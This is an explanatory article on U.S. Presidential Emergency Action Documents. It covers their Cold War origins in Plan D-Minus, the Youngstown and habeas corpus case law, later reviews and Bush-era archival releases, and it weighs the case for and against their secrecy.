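# Presidential Emergency Action Documents and Other Emergency Powers Drafted in Advance

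## What a pre-drafted emergency instrument is and how it takes effect

Governments write some of their emergency orders, regulations and laws in advance. The best-known examples are the Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs) of the United States, which are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials draft for a range of disasters and keep ready for the president's signature. Officials wrote the first PEADs under President Dwight Eisenhower in the 1950s, as part of planning for continuity of government, meaning the survival of a working national leadership after a nuclear attack. Other governments and other parts of the U.S. government have prepared regulations, whole bills and dormant statutes for much the same reason, which is that nobody may have time to write law in the worst hours of a crisis.

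A PEAD is a short, finished text that lacks only the president's signature. The texts are secret, and according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, none has ever been declassified or leaked. Archivists' lists of the papers they withheld do show the format. The Brennan Center's *Draft Presidential Emergency Action Documents* (2022) is one such list, from the files of the White House Homeland Security Council. In it, draft D-701 consists of a two-page executive order with a two-page summary and four pages of comments, and draft F-201 includes a five-page proclamation. Short documents of this type can have major effects. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide written for Congress, includes the camps that held Japanese Americans during the Second World War among the past uses of executive orders.

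### Drafts, bills and standby powers

Emergency instruments drafted in advance differ in what must still happen before they become binding. An executive draft, such as a PEAD order, takes effect when the president or a minister signs it, which one person can do in seconds.

A draft bill needs a legislature to pass it. The PEAD files include at least one text of this kind. The Brennan Center's *Binder* (2022), a list of papers from the National Security Council's legal adviser, records a seven-page packet containing a summary, a presidential message, a joint resolution and comments. Congress passes a joint resolution in the same way as a bill, so whoever drafted this one evidently expected to need Congress and expected it to be able to vote.

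A standby power is one that the legislature has already enacted but that the executive can use only after meeting a stated condition, usually by declaring an emergency. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 now sets the procedure for most such declarations. Standby powers accumulate over time, and in 1939 the attorney general counted ninety-nine of them in American statutes. Justice Robert Jackson cited that figure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* as proof that Congress could grant a president powers for a crisis without giving up control of the law.

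One instrument can activate another. For example, a president might sign a prepared proclamation that only declares an emergency, which would activate standby powers that Congress enacted decades earlier.

The documents also come in several legal forms. An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to officials. A proclamation is more often addressed to the public. Richards finds no clear difference between them in substance, although some statutes require the president to use a particular form. An emergency regulation is a rule with the force of law that a minister or agency issues under power delegated by the legislature. It tends to be more detailed than a presidential order, and might fix the size of a fuel ration and the penalty for exceeding it.

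### Why a draft carries no authority of its own

Drafting an order does not create the power to issue it. A presidential order binds people only if its authority comes from the Constitution or from Congress. President Donald Trump relied on the Defense Production Act when he moved to keep meat and poultry plants open in April 2020. The Act lets a president direct scarce materials towards national defence after making certain findings. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court gave no effect to a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had authorised it.

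A draft stored for thirty years has no more authority than one written today, and it may have less if Congress has since repealed the statute it relies on.

Congress can, however, authorize an order after a president has signed it. In 1923 President Warren Harding created an oil reserve in Alaska that included submerged land, which he may not have had the power to reserve. The Supreme Court later held that Congress had ratified the order when it passed the Alaska Statehood Act, as Richards recounts. A president could likewise sign a draft of doubtful legality and then ask Congress to approve it.

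### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on presidential power in an emergency arose from an order that President Harry Truman signed without first asking Congress. In 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers announced a strike. Truman feared for the steel supply and directed the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. He could instead have ordered the workers back for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, but, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, Congress had passed that law over his veto and it had a reputation as anti-labour.

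The steel companies sued. The Supreme Court heard argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on May 12 and 13, 1952, and ruled against the president on June 2, less than eight weeks after the order was published. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman had in effect made a law, which only Congress may do. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which classified presidential acts by what Congress had done about the same subject.

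When Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum, and a challenger carries a heavy burden. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president must rely on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where Congress's silence may in practice encourage him to act. When the act conflicts with Congress's expressed or implied will, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding that the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

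Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its lowest ebb. The government conceded that no statute authorised it. Congress had already laid down several procedures, including seizing a plant that failed to fill compulsory government orders and condemning property under eminent domain, but Truman had used none of them. The government's lawyers relied instead on an inherent presidential power to meet emergencies, which Jackson refused to recognise. He wrote that the framers knew what emergencies were and probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies."

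His scheme is especially hard to apply to secret drafts. The Supreme Court has sometimes treated a long silence in Congress as consent. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), it upheld a president's power to reserve public land after at least 252 earlier orders of the same kind had gone unchallenged. But the practice must be one "known to and acquiesced in by Congress", as the Court repeated in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). It is hard to see how a president could claim such consent for a file that Congress has never read.

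Advance approval by the executive's own lawyers does not fully settle whether an action is legal. In the 1952 steel seizure case, the Truman administration cited President Franklin Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant, which took place when Justice Robert Jackson was attorney general. Jackson found the two seizures quite different, and added that a judge could not treat press statements by an interested party's attorney as authority, "even if the advocate was himself."

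### Suspending habeas corpus

The Constitution does name one extraordinary power, the suspension of habeas corpus. Habeas corpus is a detained person's right to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. The jailer must explain the grounds, and if they don't satisfy the judge, the prisoner goes free. Article I, section 9 forbids suspending this right "unless when in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion the public Safety may require it."

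In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court said that a judge could still issue a writ of habeas corpus during a suspension, and then decide whether the suspension was constitutional and whether it covered the prisoner, as Justia's *Habeas Corpus Suspension* notes. *The Suspension Clause*, by the law professors Barrett and Katyal, is therefore perhaps a little too strong in saying that the president can hold people indefinitely without any judicial check while a suspension lasts.

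The clause does not specify who may suspend habeas corpus. The prevailing view is that only Congress can, based mostly on the clause's placement and on practice. The Heritage Foundation's *The Habeas Corpus Clause* traces the drafting. Charles Pinckney's first proposal in 1787 gave the power to the legislature and set a time limit. The convention adopted wording with neither feature and put it beside the guarantee of jury trials in the article on the courts. A committee then moved the clause to Article I, which sets out the powers of Congress, and no record survives of any debate about the move. The Supreme Court justice Joseph Story, in *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 2*, an extract from his 1833 commentaries, concluded that the right to judge whether the need had arisen "must exclusively belong to" Congress. The legal scholar Amanda Tyler repeated the argument from placement in Central Florida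 Public Media's *Can Trump suspend habeas corpus* (2025).

The view that the president can suspend the writ has some support. The final text dropped Pinckney's reference to the legislature, and Justia notes that not every clause in section 9 is directed at Congress. President Abraham Lincoln also suspended the writ on his own early in the Civil War. In May 1861 soldiers arrested John Merryman, an alleged Southern sympathiser, and held him at Fort McHenry in Maryland. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to produce him, but the commander refused, citing the president's suspension. Taney wrote that only an act of Congress could suspend the privilege, but he sent his opinion to Lincoln rather than order Merryman's release.

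Lincoln issued a broader proclamation suspending habeas corpus in September 1862, but his administration eventually sought legal backing from Congress, which provided it in an act of March 1863. His example therefore supports presidential power less strongly than it first appears to. Congress had authorized the executive in advance for the three later suspensions (in parts of South Carolina against the Ku Klux Klan, in two Philippine provinces in 1905, and in Hawaii after Pearl Harbor).

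The question came up again in 2025, when Stephen Miller, a White House deputy chief of staff, raised the possibility of suspending habeas corpus to help with deportations. Will Scharf, the staff secretary, wrote in a memorandum of April 29 that courts had generally placed the power to suspend it in Congress. He also thought the current Supreme Court "likely more amenable to revisiting these questions" than any in living memory, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House lawyer raised alarms over Stephen Miller habeas corpus proposal* (2026). The administration did not go through with the idea.

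If the prevailing view is right that only Congress can suspend habeas corpus or authorize its suspension, a prepared proclamation that suspends it on the president's authority alone would have no legal basis. The document would have to be a draft bill or rely on a statute that already delegates the power. A president could still sign the proclamation, and soldiers could act on it before a court ruled.

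### What early drafting gains and what it risks

Executive orders ordinarily take a long time to prepare. Under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, a draft goes to the White House budget office, then to the Justice Department for review of its form and legality, and then to the Federal Register's staff to be checked for errors. In practice other agencies comment too, and Richards reports that three drafts and three rounds of comments are common. But this procedure is not enforced, and Trump signed his first order restricting travel from certain countries in January 2017 "with little or no legal review", *The New York Times* reported at the time.

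Drafting early gives lawyers time before a crisis to find the right statute, narrow a clause that reaches too far, or advise against the instrument altogether. Scharf's memorandum is a fair example of what a lawyer can do with some time, though other considerations may also have stopped the habeas proposal.

Drafting an order in advance may also make an extreme measure easier to choose. Somebody who has to write a new detention order must ask colleagues for help, and some of them will object. If the order was written years ago, that argument has already taken place, among people who may have since left the government. Jackson warned of the example of Weimar Germany, where the president could suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used the power more than 250 times in thirteen years, and the suspension that Hitler obtained never ended. This is evidence that an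 extreme power gets used often when it is easy to invoke, but the Weimar power was a public clause in a constitution, so the example doesn't show that a draft kept in a safe has the same effect. A president determined to sign a drastic order could probably have one written in an afternoon, even without a prepared draft.

Secrecy seems the more serious problem. Archivists withheld the PEAD drafts as classified national security information and as confidential advice to the president. Federal law requires publication of generally applicable executive orders and proclamations, but only after the president has issued them. One commentator whom Richards cites argues that a president can avoid this requirement by calling the directive something else. A person punished under an unpublished rule might have a due process claim, but Congress and the courts still might not see the text until it is already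 in force.

Emergency measures drafted in advance can be public. A standby statute, for example, is written before the emergency, and anyone can read it. Jackson preferred such statutes because the public could know how far the powers went and the people affected could look up their rights and duties. Some details, such as where leaders would go after an attack, may need to stay hidden from an enemy, but it is much harder to justify hiding the legal basis for detaining citizens or seizing factories on that ground.

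Emergency instruments differ in who drafted them, who could read them before their use, what triggers them, when they end, and who can stop them and how soon. Some have a sunset, a date on which they lapse unless somebody renews them. Truman's steel order, which was not secret, provides a baseline for comparison. The executive branch drafted it, the public could read it once the Federal Register had printed it, and the president's signature triggered it. Jackson complained that nobody knew "on what contingency it would end." The companies that had lost control of their mills went to court, and the Supreme Court stopped the order in less than eight weeks.

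## The first Presidential Emergency Action Documents, 1955 to 1979

The first PEADs grew out of Operation Alert, a series of rehearsals for nuclear war that the Eisenhower administration ran in the 1950s. During these drills, federal agencies opened relocation sites outside Washington. The 1955 drill convinced the White House that a president would need certain documents written before an attack. On March 2, 1956, the Cabinet secretary circulated the White House's *Emergency Action Papers* (1956), a two-page top-secret paper. It told agencies to decide which presidential actions were of "supreme national importance" and to prepare, copy and distribute the documents for those actions.

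The drafting therefore began in the departments, and each had good reason to read the others' drafts closely.

### Three drafts from 1956

A lawyer at the Central Intelligence Agency did that in *Operation Alert Documents No. 1, 2, and 3* (1956), an October 8 memorandum on how three draft proclamations would affect the agency.

Document No. 1 proclaimed an unlimited national emergency and a state of war. Its preamble explained that the emergency declared during the Korean War had not activated some of the statutes that depend on a threat of war involving the United States, because that proclamation did not rest on such a threat. The new draft stated that a foreign power was attacking the country. The lawyer assumed that Congress would not have declared war by then, and read the proclamation as a way to activate every statute that applies in such an emergency. One of these statutes eased the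 limits on what agencies could spend on rented buildings. Another let the president control the movement of aliens across the border and required citizens to carry valid passports. The lawyer thought the second statute might help the CIA track people who interested it, if the agency hid its involvement.

Document No. 2 proclaimed a state of civil defense emergency, which would activate standby powers in the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950. Under these powers, the president could order federal agencies to lend staff, materials and buildings to help the states, but he first had to consider the military's needs. The lawyer argued that this condition seemed to require the president to leave out the CIA because of its close ties to the Defense Department, but still advised the agency to ask the department for support.

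Document No. 3 went furthest. It stated that the attack had caused widespread destruction and that local governments could no longer function. It gave the civil defense administrator temporary power to do whatever was necessary to keep government and welfare services going. He could require "voluntary and involuntary services of all persons", except members of the armed forces, and move people wherever he needed their labour.

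In the memorandum, the CIA lawyer asked for the agency's staff to be exempt from compulsory labour on the same terms as the armed forces, but raised no objection to compulsory labour as such. The agency could probably have negotiated an exemption with the administrator after an attack, but the lawyer thought it wiser to have the text changed before any president issued it.

The FBI took a similar position in 1958. Its *Defense Plans Presidential Emergency Action Documents* (2010), a released file of memoranda from 1958 to 1979, includes a request that no emergency proclamation put the bureau's staff under another agency's control. Both agencies could bargain because they had read the drafts, but the people whom the administrator might have put to work had no chance to do so.

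### From proposal to signature

By 1959 officials were following a fixed procedure, which an annex to the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization's *Federal Emergency Plan D-Minus* (1959) describes in detail. The office, part of the president's executive staff, coordinated planning for an attack on the United States.

An agency first submitted a short summary of the action it proposed. A committee at the mobilization office compared the summary with other emergency plans and recommended approving, changing or rejecting it. The agency wrote the document itself only after the summary had gone into the plan. It attached a cover sheet listing the agencies that would have to act on the draft and the conditions for using it, such as an attack on the continental United States. A separate statement cited the relevant statutes and any wartime precedent, and warned of "problems, ramifications or delicate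 aspects".

The mobilization office checked the draft and sent it to the Bureau of the Budget to get comments from other agencies. The Justice Department then reviewed the draft's form and legality before it went to the White House. Nobody outside the executive branch took part. Kennedy later set a similar process for ordinary executive orders, so a PEAD probably received at least as much legal review as an order signed in peacetime.

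The president approved each document for planning purposes and for inclusion in his Emergency File, which staff kept within his reach at all times. His approval did not commit him to anything. According to the FBI file, Brigadier General Andrew Goodpaster, the White House staff secretary, told the agencies this at a meeting on June 26, 1958. Eisenhower had approved eight documents by then.

The mobilization office made numbered photographic copies. Each agency concerned received one for its head's emergency file and one for its relocation site, and could not make more. Two further copies went to the relocation site of the Federal Register's staff. Each document had a code word, and each agency had to keep the list matching code words to documents in a sealed envelope in a different safe. After the president signed documents, the White House would send out their code words. The sample message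 in the annex uses words such as BANANA and GOLDEN, and shows how to change a draft by quoting the new wording of a line. An agency that held a signed document was to carry it out immediately and "without further direction". The text stopped being secret once the president had signed it.

In June 1958 an official at one agency opened his envelope, and the government had to recall and replace the lists. In August 1959 inspectors visited the FBI's relocation site at Quantico, Virginia, counted the pages of every document to check that the papers were all there, and left after twenty minutes. A separate annual review considered whether each draft still made sense, and the agency responsible had twenty days to propose changes.

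An agency could copy the language of a PEAD into its own directives, so that it could train staff and write detailed plans, as long as it presented the wording as its own and did not mention the PEAD. This rule makes the secret drafts harder to trace, because some of their sentences may have appeared in ordinary agency regulations without attribution.

### Plan D-Minus

Plan D-Minus dealt with the aftermath of a surprise Soviet nuclear attack, in which missiles might have arrived without any warning. The planners assumed that 48 million people, more than a quarter of the population, would be killed or fatally injured. Another 12 million would have injuries from which they might recover, and about 120 million would be unhurt. Washington would be unusable and many of the highest officials would be casualties, but the president's relocated office would still be working. Banking would have collapsed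 in the damaged areas.

The plan lists the actions a president might take, each in a sentence or two and usually with a number. The full texts, which the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization called implementing documents, circulated separately. Someone with only the plan would have known that a proclamation on "persons considered dangerous to national security" existed, but not its wording.

The most urgent items were the H-Hour actions, which the president was to consider immediately, wherever he was. They included proclamations of an unlimited emergency, a civil defense emergency and an act of war against the United States. Others would convene Congress, control the border, restrict enemy aliens and authorise the arrest of people considered dangerous. An executive order would create an Office of Censorship to read messages crossing the border, while the domestic press would follow a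 voluntary code.

Two of the H-Hour proclamations dealt with the collapse of local government. Under A1-69, the director of the mobilization office could take over the functions of any state or local government that he found "unable or unwilling" to perform them. According to the FBI file, he had to keep the area as small as practicable and hand control back as soon as practicable. Under A1-42, the secretary of defense would keep order and enforce the law instead. He was not to interfere with functioning civilian courts unless they materially interfered with military necessity. The planners meant the president to issue A1-42 only if A1-69 proved inadequate, so they preferred civilian control. Both drafts suspended habeas corpus in the areas they covered.

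D-Day actions were to follow as soon as possible on the same day. One order would extend liability for military service to all men aged 18 to 46. Another would set up a substitute for the Federal Register, and several would create emergency agencies for transport, communications and economic stabilization.

Reserve actions could wait until conditions called for them, and they included most of the actions involving Congress. One was a request for a declaration of war, with a joint resolution already drafted "confirming and ratifying" what the president had done since the attack. Another was a long bill called the War Resources Act, which covered requisition, plant seizures, wages and prices, and control of employment.

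A president could consider the H-Hour actions on intelligence that an enemy had launched an attack, before any weapon had landed. Agencies were to act as soon as they recognised a code word, so a false alarm might have led to mass arrests.

Some emergency powers needed no further signature once an attack occurred. An order Eisenhower issued in October 1955 let the head of defence mobilization release strategic materials from government stockpiles after an enemy attack on the continental United States.

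The planners also wrote down a legal theory. Drafters were to rely on statutes where they existed. If no statute existed and waiting for Congress would endanger national security, they were to rely on "the extraordinary powers of the President under the Constitution" and ask for legislation as soon as possible. Justice Jackson had rejected a similar theory seven years earlier, in the steel seizure case. The planners applied their own theory only to the worst case. Under Plan C, a companion plan that did not assume a civil defense emergency, every action had to rest on existing law or wait for a new act of Congress.

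### The letters to private citizens

Eisenhower chose in advance some of the people who would run emergency agencies. On March 6, 1958, he signed letters to six private citizens, two Cabinet secretaries and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, granting each of them authority in a national emergency, according to CONELRAD (2004), a website on Cold War history. The government did not announce any of the appointments.

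One of the six was Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS. According to Fox News' *Eisenhower had plan for continuity of government*, Eisenhower called him to the White House a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and asked him to run a federal communications agency after an attack. He would have been responsible for keeping telephones, radio and television working. Stanton had no experience in government and later said the breadth of the job had startled him.

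The letters remained in effect after the president who signed them left office. In August 1961 Frederick Dutton, an assistant to President Kennedy, reminded the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that "ten private citizens" held classified letters giving them authority over parts of the economy and society. History News Network's *Atomic Secrets* (2006), which quotes Dutton's memorandum, notes that the letters had no expiry dates. The phrase "private citizens" was slightly inaccurate, since three of the recipients in March 1958 already held public office.

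The letters match Plan D-Minus closely. The plan includes an order creating an Emergency Communications Agency, and Stanton's letter would have made him its head. It is reasonable to infer that the planners designed the orders and letters to work together, though nothing released so far proves it. The legal basis of the letters is also unclear. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for the most senior federal officers, and a private letter cannot replace it. A surviving Senate might have confirmed Stanton later, but until then his authority over an entire industry would have rested on a letter that almost nobody knew existed.

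### Documented and inferred powers

Later writers have attributed a wide range of powers to the PEADs, on uneven evidence. Officials who had the text in front of them summarized some of these powers. For others, the only evidence is a title or a statement of policy that some draft presumably carried out.

| Power | Draft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory labour | Operation Alert Document No. 3, 1956 | The CIA memorandum quotes the text. Whether the clause survived into later drafts is unknown. |
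| Taking over local government | A1-69, 1958 | FBI officials summarised the text. |
| Military control of designated areas | A1-42 and A1-70, 1958 | FBI officials summarised the texts. |
| Suspending habeas corpus, with arrests and searches | A1-8, 1958 | FBI officials gave the full title and a summary. |
| Censoring messages that cross the border | A4-2 | One sentence in Plan D-Minus describes it. |
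| Requisitioning private property | War Resources Act and a directive from the mobilization office | Plan D-Minus gives titles and a definition that implies fair payment. |
| Enforced billeting and limits on movement | No presidential draft named | Plan D-Minus states the policy. A draft behind it is an inference. |

None of the titles in the released papers uses the term "martial law", but FBI officials discussed A1-42 and A1-69 under the heading "martial law or substitutes therefor", which seems a fair description of A1-42 at least.

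More of the original wording may be available than these summaries suggest. In *The Atomic Midwife* (2010), a law review article on Eisenhower's continuity plans, Matthew Conaty says he used recently declassified material from the Eisenhower library, including "the actual proclamations and executive orders". That is hard to reconcile with the Brennan Center's statement that no PEAD has ever been declassified. The texts he used may be drafts written for the Operation Alert drills, which came before the president's Emergency File.

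### The planners' case and Conaty's objections

Plan D-Minus assumed that Washington would be destroyed and many senior officials killed. The lawyers who normally write a president's orders might also be dead, and Congress might be scattered or unable to meet. Yet the president would need to ration food, move troops and keep order within hours. Orders drafted in advance would let him act without waiting for lawyers or Congress. The planners also showed some respect for Congress, since they put the proclamation convening it among the first things a president should consider.

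Conaty doubts that Congress or the courts could have regained control once a president had signed. He concludes that effective resistance to a "constitutional dictatorship" would be impossible, because the president would be using the military under a theory of defensive war and the other branches have built-in limits.

Central to his argument is the point that Congress has few independent means of finding out how severe a disaster is or how long it will last, and no agreed criteria for deciding when it is over. A1-69 shows the difficulty. The official who judged that a state government was "unable or unwilling" to function would also have taken over its work. With the telephone lines down, a surviving committee of Congress would have had to rely largely on that official for its facts.

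Conaty also argues that the courts might refuse to hear a dispute. When the steel companies sued in 1952, they had working courts, a published order and a president who obeyed the ruling. Under A1-42, a commander could override a court that interfered with military necessity, and a detained person's usual remedy would be suspended.

Conaty's conclusion may be too strong for the case the planners had in mind. No president ever signed these drafts, so nobody knows how survivors would have behaved, and a government that had lost its capital might have struggled to impose a dictatorship. Plan D-Minus relied mainly on the states for the ordinary work of government. His argument is stronger for a smaller crisis, where the executive branch is intact and can carry out its orders. The drafts that FBI officials summarised typically began with a statement that foreign forces had attacked the country,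 which would have made them harder to use for anything less. But the president could change the wording, and the conditions on the cover sheet did not bind him.

The planners had a good case for writing drafts early, but a much weaker one for hiding them from Congress. In April 1959 every member of Congress was available to consider the War Resources Act. Congress had enacted standby powers for this type of emergency in 1950, and it could have done so again, with time limits and a public debate. Instead the bill went into the Reserve group, for survivors to pass after an attack. One possible reason is that Congress might have rejected it. Under Jackson's scheme in the steel case, a rejection could have left the president in a weaker legal position than if Congress had not acted. This gave the planners an incentive to avoid a vote, though there is no evidence that anyone in the mobilization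 office reasoned this way.

### The 1967 review and the problem of outdated drafts

In November 1967 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a comprehensive review of the PEADs by a special committee under the attorney general. The Justice Department asked the FBI whether three of the drafts were still adequate. One was A1-8, the proclamation suspending habeas corpus and authorising arrests, searches and seizures. FBI officials replied that it was adequate for its purpose and left the constitutional question to the department. An internal memorandum added that the action would be "outside judicial review", which goes further than *Ex parte Milligan* allows.

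The department's Office of Legal Counsel was less satisfied. It proposed putting the suspension of habeas corpus in a separate document and making the arrests conform to a 1950 statute on emergency detention. FBI officials accepted the separate document but fought the change to the arrests. In February 1968 the department proposed limiting any suspension to particular geographic areas and to no more than thirty days. The time limit would have partly addressed Conaty's complaint that nobody had defined when the emergency would end.

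Johnson approved a new set of documents on March 21, 1968. The final text may have included the thirty-day limit, but that is an inference. By 1978 a separate order, PEAD 21, provided for a "temporary suspension" of habeas corpus. That wording fits the proposal but doesn't give a number of days.

Johnson also asked the committee to prepare for a "light" or "limited" nuclear attack. Until then, the strongest argument for the drafts had been the possibility of a catastrophe on the scale assumed in Plan D-Minus. His request moved the planning towards emergencies that Congress and the courts would probably survive. A new Plan D replaced D-Minus the same year.

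Over the next decade, changes in the law made several drafts outdated. PEAD 16 authorised the secretary of state to control and repatriate foreign diplomats, and the FBI had a programme for detaining enemy diplomats in support of such an order. In 1972 the United States became bound by the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which requires a government to let diplomats leave even in wartime, but the FBI did not cancel the programme until 1978. In 1976 the State Department suggested that two drafts on foreign officials and enemy property did not need the president's immediate attention, and that he could delegate the powers in advance.

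PEAD 5 provided for the detention of enemy aliens. When the Justice Department asked for comments in 1976, FBI officials answered that they had just abolished the index they would have drawn the names from. They added that interning people by nationality, as the government had done with Japanese Americans, would be of "questionable legitimacy".

The problem remained two years later, when a drill called REX-78 tested the government's emergency plans. The Justice Department reported afterwards that an executive order and the attorney general's guidelines barred the FBI from compiling a list of enemy aliens to arrest under the PEAD. A president could still have signed the document, but the FBI would have had no list to work from. In January 1979 the bureau confirmed that it would not keep one without specific instructions from the attorney general.

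## Presidential Emergency Action Documents since 1980: revision, secrecy and oversight

The Office of Legal Counsel, about two dozen Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch on what the law allows, now keeps the PEADs up to date. According to the Justice Department's *FY 2018 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, the office first prepared the current series in 1989 and updated it in 2008 under a presidential directive. PEADs had existed for more than thirty years by 1989, so the lawyers probably rewrote or replaced an older set.

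The department defines PEADs as "pre-coordinated legal documents" that carry out a president's decision, or pass on a president's request, in an emergency that has interrupted the usual work of government or Congress. The definition does not require a war or an attack, so a pandemic that kept Congress from meeting would seem to qualify. The set as a whole is classified Secret, but each document becomes unclassified once the president signs it, much as in 1959.

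In fiscal year 2012 the office began checking the documents again with the White House counsel and National Security Council staff. The lawyers were to make sure that each document reflected current law and suited its intended emergency. Five years later the department still described this work as under way. The same office reviews about 190 proposed executive orders and proclamations a year, and those presumably come first because someone is waiting for them. Outdated drafts may therefore be a problem now, as they were in the 1970s.

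The budget paper puts the number of documents at "approximately 56". The Brennan Center says there were 48 a couple of decades before 2017 and traces the increase to the George W. Bush administration.

### The George W. Bush review

Most of what outsiders know about the modern PEADs comes from papers that the Brennan Center obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library under the Freedom of Information Act. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) describes them. White House officials began a broad review of the president's emergency powers in 2004 and returned to it in 2006 and 2008. The library released just over 500 pages and withheld about 6,000.

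The review may have been a second attempt. The Brennan Center also published a binder from the National Security Council's legal adviser. The binder once held a memorandum dated February 19, 2002, titled "Final PEAD Review & Update", with a twenty-page attachment. Officials were evidently working on the drafts within months of the September 11 attacks.

A released schedule that the Homeland Security Council kept in the summer of 2008 lists 23 drafts by code and records where each one was in the review process. It is in *PEADS (Presidential Emergency Action Documents)*, a George W. Bush Library folder from the White House counsel's office. Drafts went back and forth between the White House and the Office of Legal Counsel for at least two rounds before final approval. In one version of the list, A-101 had come back for final approval, G-103 was in its second round at the White House, and the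 Office of Legal Counsel was still reviewing E-201.

The schedule also names the reviewers. The vice president's office was assigned to review most of the drafts. The budget office was assigned only A-303, which might have involved money, though that is a guess.

### Reading a withdrawal sheet

When archivists remove a paper from a folder, they leave a sheet that gives the paper's type, length, sometimes its date, and the legal ground for withholding it. The sheets in the counsel's folder show that D-501 was a three-page executive order with two pages of comments. B-201 had two four-page versions, A and B, both dated July 6, 2008. The president may have been meant to choose between them.

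Four orders, D-601 to D-604, were two pages each, and the reviewers' comments on them filled 34 pages. The comments might have been objections, or just routine corrections and legal citations.

The D-600 series could be the drafts on communications. The older binder has only one draft in that series, D-601, while the 2008 folder has four. This fits the Brennan Center's finding that the Bush administration inherited one communications draft and apparently added three more. But the match may be a coincidence, since D-401 to D-404 is also a group of four.

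### Communications, detention and passports

The Brennan Center's account of the communications drafts is better supported. Released notes discuss section 706 of the Communications Act, a wartime power over communications facilities, and refer to a PEAD that would use it. A National Security Council official called the statute "very broad". The Center worries that a president might read the law's phrase "wire communications" to include the internet and claim a "kill switch" over much of it.

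The notes show that officials had a draft based on the statute and were interested in how far the statute reached, but not that any draft would have shut down the internet. The same section allows a president to give defence messages priority on the network, and an order to do that could look the same on a withdrawal sheet as an order to shut the network down.

The only evidence on habeas corpus is one line in an internal memorandum from June 2008. According to the memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel was still revising one of the Justice Department's documents "in light of recent Supreme Court opinion." On June 12 the Court had decided *Boumediene v. Bush*, which held that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay had a constitutional right to challenge their detention in court. The Brennan Center concludes that the opinion must be *Boumediene* and that the Cold War drafts suspending habeas corpus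 had survived in some form.

No other decision from those months seems to fit as well. The conclusion about the draft itself is less certain, because *Boumediene* would matter both to a proclamation that suspended habeas corpus and to an order that detained foreigners but left the courts open. PEAD 5, the old draft on enemy aliens, was of the second type. How the lawyers resolved the problem is unknown. The Brennan Center found no sign that the administration withdrew any document, and eight new ones brought the total to 56.

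The passport evidence is weaker. Officials highlighted a 1978 provision that lets the government restrict the use of American passports because of war, armed hostilities or imminent danger to travellers. Presidents have used it to ban travel to particular countries, including Lebanon and North Korea. A draft that restricted travel much more widely would be serious, but passport controls had been part of the plans since 1956, and a lawyer updating an old draft would have had to look up this provision whatever the draft said.

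The papers also cite Proclamation 7463, which declared a national emergency after September 11, in connection with one or more PEADs. The Brennan Center presumes that those drafts would use some of the many statutory powers that such a declaration makes available. If so, those drafts would rest on powers granted by Congress, a much stronger legal basis than the Eisenhower planners' theory of extraordinary presidential power.

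William Arkin, a specialist on PEADs who read the released papers for the Brennan Center, noticed that they deal almost entirely with civilian agencies. He suspects that officials discussed the military's role at a higher level of classification. If he is right, even the list of withheld papers may omit the most drastic drafts, and the full number may be higher than 56.

### Whether any PEAD has been released

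A guide to records at another presidential library raises some doubt about the Brennan Center's statement that no PEAD has ever been declassified or leaked. The George H.W. Bush Library (2018) describes one group of its papers as "a collection of draft Presidential Emergency Action Directive documents for various possible events". The group also includes forms, divider tabs, cover sheets and notes on classification. Archivists processed it in September 2018 in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

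George H. W. Bush took office in January 1989, and the Office of Legal Counsel prepared its series that year, so these documents could well be early versions of the modern PEADs. The library's use of "Directive" instead of "Document" probably means little, since the Clinton library's archivists do the same.

But the guide describes what the collection contains, and some of the contents may still be closed. In the younger Bush's binder, archivists declassified the cover pages and withheld the drafts behind them. The elder Bush's collection could likewise have open tabs and cover sheets but closed drafts. A researcher could probably find out by asking the library for the boxes. Matthew Conaty's use of Eisenhower-era proclamations is another reason for caution. It is safer to say that nobody is known to have published the text of a PEAD from the modern series.

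President Bill Clinton's papers show that officials considered emergency powers for a technical failure. Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and governments feared that these machines would malfunction when 1999 became 2000. A Clinton Library list covering about 7,800 pages of papers includes several folders from the White House counsel's office on "Y2K Emergency Powers" and the legal authorities of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A second set of records at the library contains messages in which members of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion discussed the emergency authorities of individual agencies.

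Archivists searching the National Security Council's email for the word "PEAD" found messages from April 1994 and from January 1999 to December 2000. Neither list mentions a PEAD written for a computer failure. The later messages overlap with preparations for the year 2000, when somebody might naturally have asked whether an existing draft applied, but they continue for almost a year after the changeover. Most of the 7,800 pages concern economic sanctions. On this evidence, the council was mainly interested in the powers that agencies already had.

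### Arguments for and against secrecy

The archivists withheld the Bush drafts on two grounds, national security and the confidentiality of advice to the president, and there is a reasonable argument for each. An enemy who knew which orders a president would sign, and in what circumstances, could plan around them. A text describing how the government would replace a damaged communications network also reveals which damage the government fears most. Lawyers who expect their comments to be published may leave out the doubts that make their advice useful. Publication could also cause alarm, because people might take a newly revised proclamation on habeas corpus as a sign that the government planned to issue it.

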